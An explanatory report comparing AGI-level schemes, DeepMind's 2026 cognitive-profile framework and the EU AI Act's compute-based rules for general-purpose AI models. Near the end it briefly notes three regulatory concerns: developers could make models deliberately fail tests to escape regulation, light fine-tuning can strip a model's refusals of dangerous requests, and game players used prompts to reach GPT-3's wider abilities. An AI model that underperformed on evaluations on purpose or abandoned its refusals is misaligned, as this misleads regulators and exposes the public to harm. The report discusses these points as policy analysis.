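Gato is harder to classify. It performs many tasks, but its developers chose them in advance, which fits "set of tasks" better than a general ability to learn. Someone who gave more weight to fine-tuning could put it in the general column. Its performance level is a guess, since a proper rating would need its percentile on each kind of task.

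### The missing benchmark

The main weakness of the 2023 paper is that it offers no test for assigning the levels. Morris and colleagues thought choosing the tasks was too complex for one paper and needed people from many disciplines and organisations. They also declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass. Their definition refers to "most tasks", but they expected the eventual requirement to be "a very high percentage", probably short of 100%.

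These two standards can give the same test results very different ratings. Suppose a system is tested on 100 tasks. It reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 55, falls between the 50th and 90th on 25, and only matches an unskilled person on the other 20. If a level requires meeting its threshold on a simple majority of tasks, the system is Expert (Level 3). If it requires 75%, the system is Competent, because it reaches at least the 50th percentile on 80 tasks. If it requires 90%, the system is only Emerging.

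It is also unclear whether to test a system at its best or as people normally use it. The fourth principle favours testing it at its best. But Morris and colleagues also want benchmarks that approximate real use, and they suggest that DALL-E 2, an Expert system in theory, might be only Competent in practice because most users struggled to write good prompts. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with and without preserved reasoning showed that the choice can make a large difference.

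Morris and colleagues acknowledged most of these gaps and called their placements approximate. But until someone specifies which tasks count and what share of them a system must perform at the required level, "Competent AGI" is not much more precise than "effectively performing a range of distinct tasks".

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, DeepMind proposed a way to test systems, and it posted the preprint in May. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Morris, Dafoe and Legg worked on both this paper and *Levels of AGI*.

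The test has three steps:

1. Give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an outside body should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

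A system that beats 620 of 1,000 people at memory tasks, for example, is at the 62nd percentile for memory. The ten results form a profile, which is more informative than an average. A system at the 99th percentile in nine faculties and the 20th in metacognition would average 91, hiding a serious weakness. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with such a weakness to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, though they say researchers still need to establish how each faculty affects practical work.

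The metacognition tests would be especially useful for the advanced grade of GPAIS. They cover how well a system can identify its own limits, detect its errors, and change its approach in response. They also cover calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated system assigns 80% confidence to each of a set of answers, about 80% of them are right.

Burnell and colleagues give no way to convert a profile into a level. The two papers also compare systems with different groups of people: the 2023 levels use adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework uses adults with a general education. Most of those adults can't program, so a model could outperform 95% of them at coding and still be worse than the median programmer. That model would look outstanding in the 2026 framework but miss Level 2 for coding in the 2023 levels.

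Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems but no results for real ones. They found large gaps in the existing tests, and in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and Kelly announced that DeepMind was offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five faculties with the largest gaps. One entrant's *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning test in which models schedule employees' shifts and software calculates the best possible answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with 100 out of 100 on small schedules and 53.8 on large ones. The entry includes no human scores, so it doesn't show how many people Gemini would beat.

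According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues used a competing framework for measuring AGI to score GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the serious weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts like this do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They may be right, but their own framework has not yet been used to make such a comparison for any model.

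### The level of a frontier model in late 2026

DeepMind does not appear to have published a level for any 2026 model. The nearest thing is a comment by its co-founder Shane Legg, who worked on both papers. In September 2026 he said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived and gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. He was disagreeing with people including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history rather than a measurement.

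Legg's comment doesn't settle the model's level, because DeepMind now defines AGI as a system with *all* the cognitive abilities of the human brain, whereas Level 2 requires median skill at only *most* cognitive tasks. DeepMind researchers have also raised the threshold for superintelligence, the top level of the scale. In 2023 it only had to outperform every individual human, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more capable than large organisations of humans.

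The case for Level 2 is strong on the 2023 criteria. Morris and colleagues gave two examples of ChatGPT's weaknesses, mathematics and factual accuracy, and the best models have since become far better at both. Few skilled adults could match two AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues mention: a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

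The case against Level 2 rests on the weaknesses that also keep the model from being an advanced GPAIS, especially unreliable self-knowledge and limited lasting learning. Failures on easy tasks are further evidence, since Morris and colleagues write that they can show that a system has not reached a level. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that DeepMind is now collecting more of these failures and has offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail.

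If "most tasks" means a majority, Competent AGI is the best estimate, though the model may be Expert. If it means nine tasks in ten, or if every metacognitive skill is required, Emerging AGI is the safer estimate. The first reading is closer to the wording of the definition, but no one has compared a frontier model with skilled adults across a representative set of cognitive tasks.

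## Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose AI models count as general-purpose under its definitions, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect these duties. Triguero and colleagues wrote Definition 5 for a different purpose, to organise a field of research.

### From the 2022 draft to the adopted law

On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council of the EU agreed on the draft that Triguero and colleagues found far too inclusive. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023.

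The European Parliament adopted a different text on 14 June 2023, which defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can be used in and adapted to a wide range of applications for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed. Gutierrez and colleagues said this resembled their own definition. Both rely on unintended uses, whereas the Council's draft relied on what the provider intended. Parliament also wanted separate duties for foundation models. Triguero and colleagues, writing during the negotiations, mention registration in an EU database and, for generative models, public summaries of copyrighted training data.

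Parliament and the Council reached a compromise on the Act on 9 December 2023, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the database European Sources Online. Triguero and colleagues posted their final preprint a month before the compromise, so they commented only on drafts, and any comparison with the adopted Act is an inference.

### Models and systems

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines models and systems separately. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many later systems or applications. Training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", or learning from raw data without human labels, is given only as an example, so a model trained another way could qualify.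 The definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market.

Article 3(66) defines general-purpose AI systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* paraphrases the definition as a system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, directly or inside other AI systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has run on the model GPT-4.

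Article 3(63) is worded similarly to Definition 5, which requires a system to perform "a range of distinct tasks" effectively, and both are vague in the same places. The article "does not set out specific criteria" that providers can apply to their own models, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Providers of GPAI models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

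A GPAI model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as additions. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception if it supplies evidence, but safety measures are not grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

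This standard rises as AI improves. A new model could be trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and still not be classified this way if rival models were sufficiently more capable. The GPAIS grades and DeepMind's levels do not rise with AI progress, because they compare a system with fixed descriptions or with people.

### The compute test

The Commission thought it was not feasible to list the tasks that a GPAI model must perform, so its July 2025 guidelines use an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

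A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with one billion parameters would therefore need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. The Commission chose compute because providers can usually estimate it easily, but calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

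DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the consultation draft set the threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were unrepresentative because they were non-commercial research projects. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new threshold and another 126 that might exceed it.

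A model that passes the test is still not a GPAI model if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. An exceptionally general model can be a GPAI model even if it fails the test.

Because of these exceptions, providers still have to judge how general a model is, which the compute test was meant to avoid. Transcription alone is an easy case, but a model that transcribes, translates and summarizes meetings is harder to classify because the guidelines don't specify how many tasks a model can do and still count as narrow.

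### Modified models

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another company's GPAI model normally becomes the provider of a new GPAI model only if the additional training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the original model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A publisher then fine-tunes it on two billion tokens from its archive.

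- Original training: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Threshold for the publisher: one third of that, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The publisher is 2,500 times below the threshold. It would need more than five trillion tokens, a third of the original amount of data, to cross it.

If the publisher can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one without. In this example the fixed threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 27 times lower than the normal one. A company that used 10²³ FLOP on the same modification would become a provider only if it didn't know the original figure.

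The Commission expects few companies to cross either threshold for now. Ordinary fine-tuning can make a system open-world in Triguero and colleagues' sense, but it rarely turns a company into a GPAI provider. This spares many small firms paperwork. The weakness is that a little extra training can sometimes change a model's behaviour a lot, for example by making it stop refusing dangerous requests.

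### The rules in late 2026

The duties on GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and models that were on the market before the duties applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). On 30 July 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown still gave the threshold as 10²³ FLOP, and the Commission does not appear to have revised it since.

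*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left both general-purpose definitions unchanged. The main relevant change is that the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer also made the underlying GPAI model. For instance, it would supervise both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, while national authorities would normally supervise another company's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model.

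### Where the boundaries differ

The Act covers much less of AI research than the GPAIS scheme does. For example, the company's network for sorting vehicles, pets and tomatoes is a closed-world GPAIS. If training takes 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per photograph and goes through all 15,000 photographs 100 times, the total is 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Commission's threshold is almost three million times higher, and the network produces labels, not language or pictures, so it is not a GPAI model. The company's product therefore contains no GPAI model and is not legally a general-purpose AI system.

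AutoML-Zero falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models for a similar reason. Neither its search nor the small programs it finds generate language, images or video. Researchers can learn something about generality from both examples, but a regulator would gain little by requiring the developers to write documentation for the AI Office.

The model-based rules also leave out some of what makes a system capable. Changing the harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, and training compute can't reflect such a difference. The GPAIS scheme can account for it because it classifies whole systems. The law can do so to a lesser extent. For example, a provider that contests a systemic-risk classification should tell the Commission what tools it expects the model to use.

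Compute is much easier to check than the four characteristics in Definition 5. Two engineers with the same training records should get similar FLOP figures, but they could easily disagree about whether a model proactively acknowledges its limits. The characteristics are closer to what people mean by generality. The law uses compute, which is more practical but sometimes leads it to classify a model by size when the model's abilities suggest a different classification.

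### The five systems

| System | GPAI model? | Training compute | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | Not needed for the verdict | No |
| Speech-transcription model | No | Unspecified, but the verdict holds even at 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Gato | Probably not | About 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, by estimate | No |
| ChatGPT of 2023 | Yes, the model behind it | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Yes | Often unpublished | Yes |

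Only the classification of the transcription model comes directly from the Commission, which uses such a model as an example. The other classifications are inferences. AlphaFold most resembles the Commission's example of a model that simulates weather or physical systems, because it does one kind of scientific task and doesn't generate language.

The Act and the GPAIS scheme disagree about Gato. It can chat and caption images, so it has the right kind of output. DeepMind published no total for its training compute, but training a network of about 1.2 billion parameters on roughly 500 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the threshold. Gato is arguably exceptionally general for its size, but it was a research model, and the Act excludes those until they reach the market.

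The missing compute figure for ChatGPT affects only the question of whether it has systemic risk. The frontier model has systemic risk regardless of its compute, because it is one of the most advanced models, whose capabilities set the legal standard.

### What a better test might need

Uuk and colleagues wanted a test that is practical, works for different kinds of AI and will not soon become outdated. They compared four approaches:

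- **Quantity** counts the distinct tasks a system can do. Someone has to maintain the list as new tasks appear.
- **Performance** measures how well it does them. A basic autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but it would do so badly.
- **Adaptability** measures how easily it learns new tasks, for instance from a few examples or none.
- **Emergence** looks for abilities that appear as a model grows. Developers may discover these only later, so failing to find any proves little.

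Article 3(63) combines quantity ("wide range") with performance ("competently"). Definition 5 includes both and adds adaptability and competence in untrained domains, the latter of which is close to emergence. Compute is not one of these four criteria, but it is related to emergence. Uuk and colleagues note that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may have abilities that the same design lacks at 10²⁰.

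They suggest that passing an agreed threshold on any one approach should be enough to qualify, although they think the four work best together. This rule could include too many systems. If the threshold were low, for example, the potato-leaf network might qualify on adaptability alone, despite handling only simple image tasks.

They also warn that developers could deliberately fail a test to avoid regulation. Compute is harder to manipulate, because training a model with less compute usually makes it less capable, whereas a developer can easily make a model give wrong answers. A sensible compromise would be to use compute to decide which models to examine, then use private tests to settle disputed cases. The tests could cover many kinds of task, set a pass mark for each and include some tasks that the model must learn from a few examples. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks in future.

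### Auditing a system whose tasks are unknown

Triguero and colleagues argue that closed-world systems are easier to regulate. An auditor can test the company's network on vehicles, pets and tomatoes because it will have no other tasks. The later tasks of an open-world system may be "largely unknown while the model is audited", so its effects are hard to anticipate even with good metrics. They also ask who is responsible when an unexpected ability causes serious harm. They want external audits, partly because such systems can produce confident falsehoods.

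The Act partly addresses this by spreading the work of assessment over time and between companies. A model's provider must give information to the companies that build on the model, which are more likely to know its eventual task. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also keep assessing it throughout its life and report serious incidents. Continuous assessment suits an open-world system much better than a single audit before release.

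But the evaluation duty covers only models with systemic risk. A GPAI model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train normally needs documentation but no systemic-risk evaluation. Systemic risk also means large-scale harm, so the duty would not cover a chatbot's confident but wrong diagnosis of disease in one farmer's potato crop.

Other parts of the Act regulate uses it considers high-risk, such as recruitment. According to Mayer Brown, under draft guidance from May 2026, the law will treat high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not rule them out. This is a clever way to handle unknown tasks, since the provider must either exclude a use or take responsibility for it, but it depends on the exclusions working in practice. Uuk and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose players could use prompts to reach the model's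 other abilities. The Omnibus has postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus makes external audits easier in some cases. When the AI Office supervises a system, it can order the company to provide access and can appoint independent auditors, but it doesn't have to do either. These powers also don't cover most systems that other companies build on the same model. The Act therefore addresses the auditing argument best for the largest models and only partly for the many smaller systems that Triguero and colleagues also call open-world.

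### Definitions outside the EU

Other governments have not settled on the EU's approach. The *Mapping* study covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which it classifies as home to a frontier developer. By 30 July 2026, only 22% of the relevant provisions it found were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategy documents, where they have fewer consequences.

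Triguero et al. distinguish five ways a definition can bring a system into scope: a written description, a numerical threshold, the context of use, a decision by a public authority, or the type of output. The EU's GPAI rules and guidelines use all of these except context of use. Because definitions can set their scope in different ways, two countries could both claim to regulate general-purpose AI but cover quite different systems.

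The study's own working definition includes large scale, training on vast unlabelled data and use as a foundation for other systems. This comes close to equating general-purpose AI with foundation models, a view that Triguero and colleagues rejected.

Numerical thresholds also differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that California's 2025 law on frontier models, though outside the paper's sample, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk but would not count as a frontier model in California.
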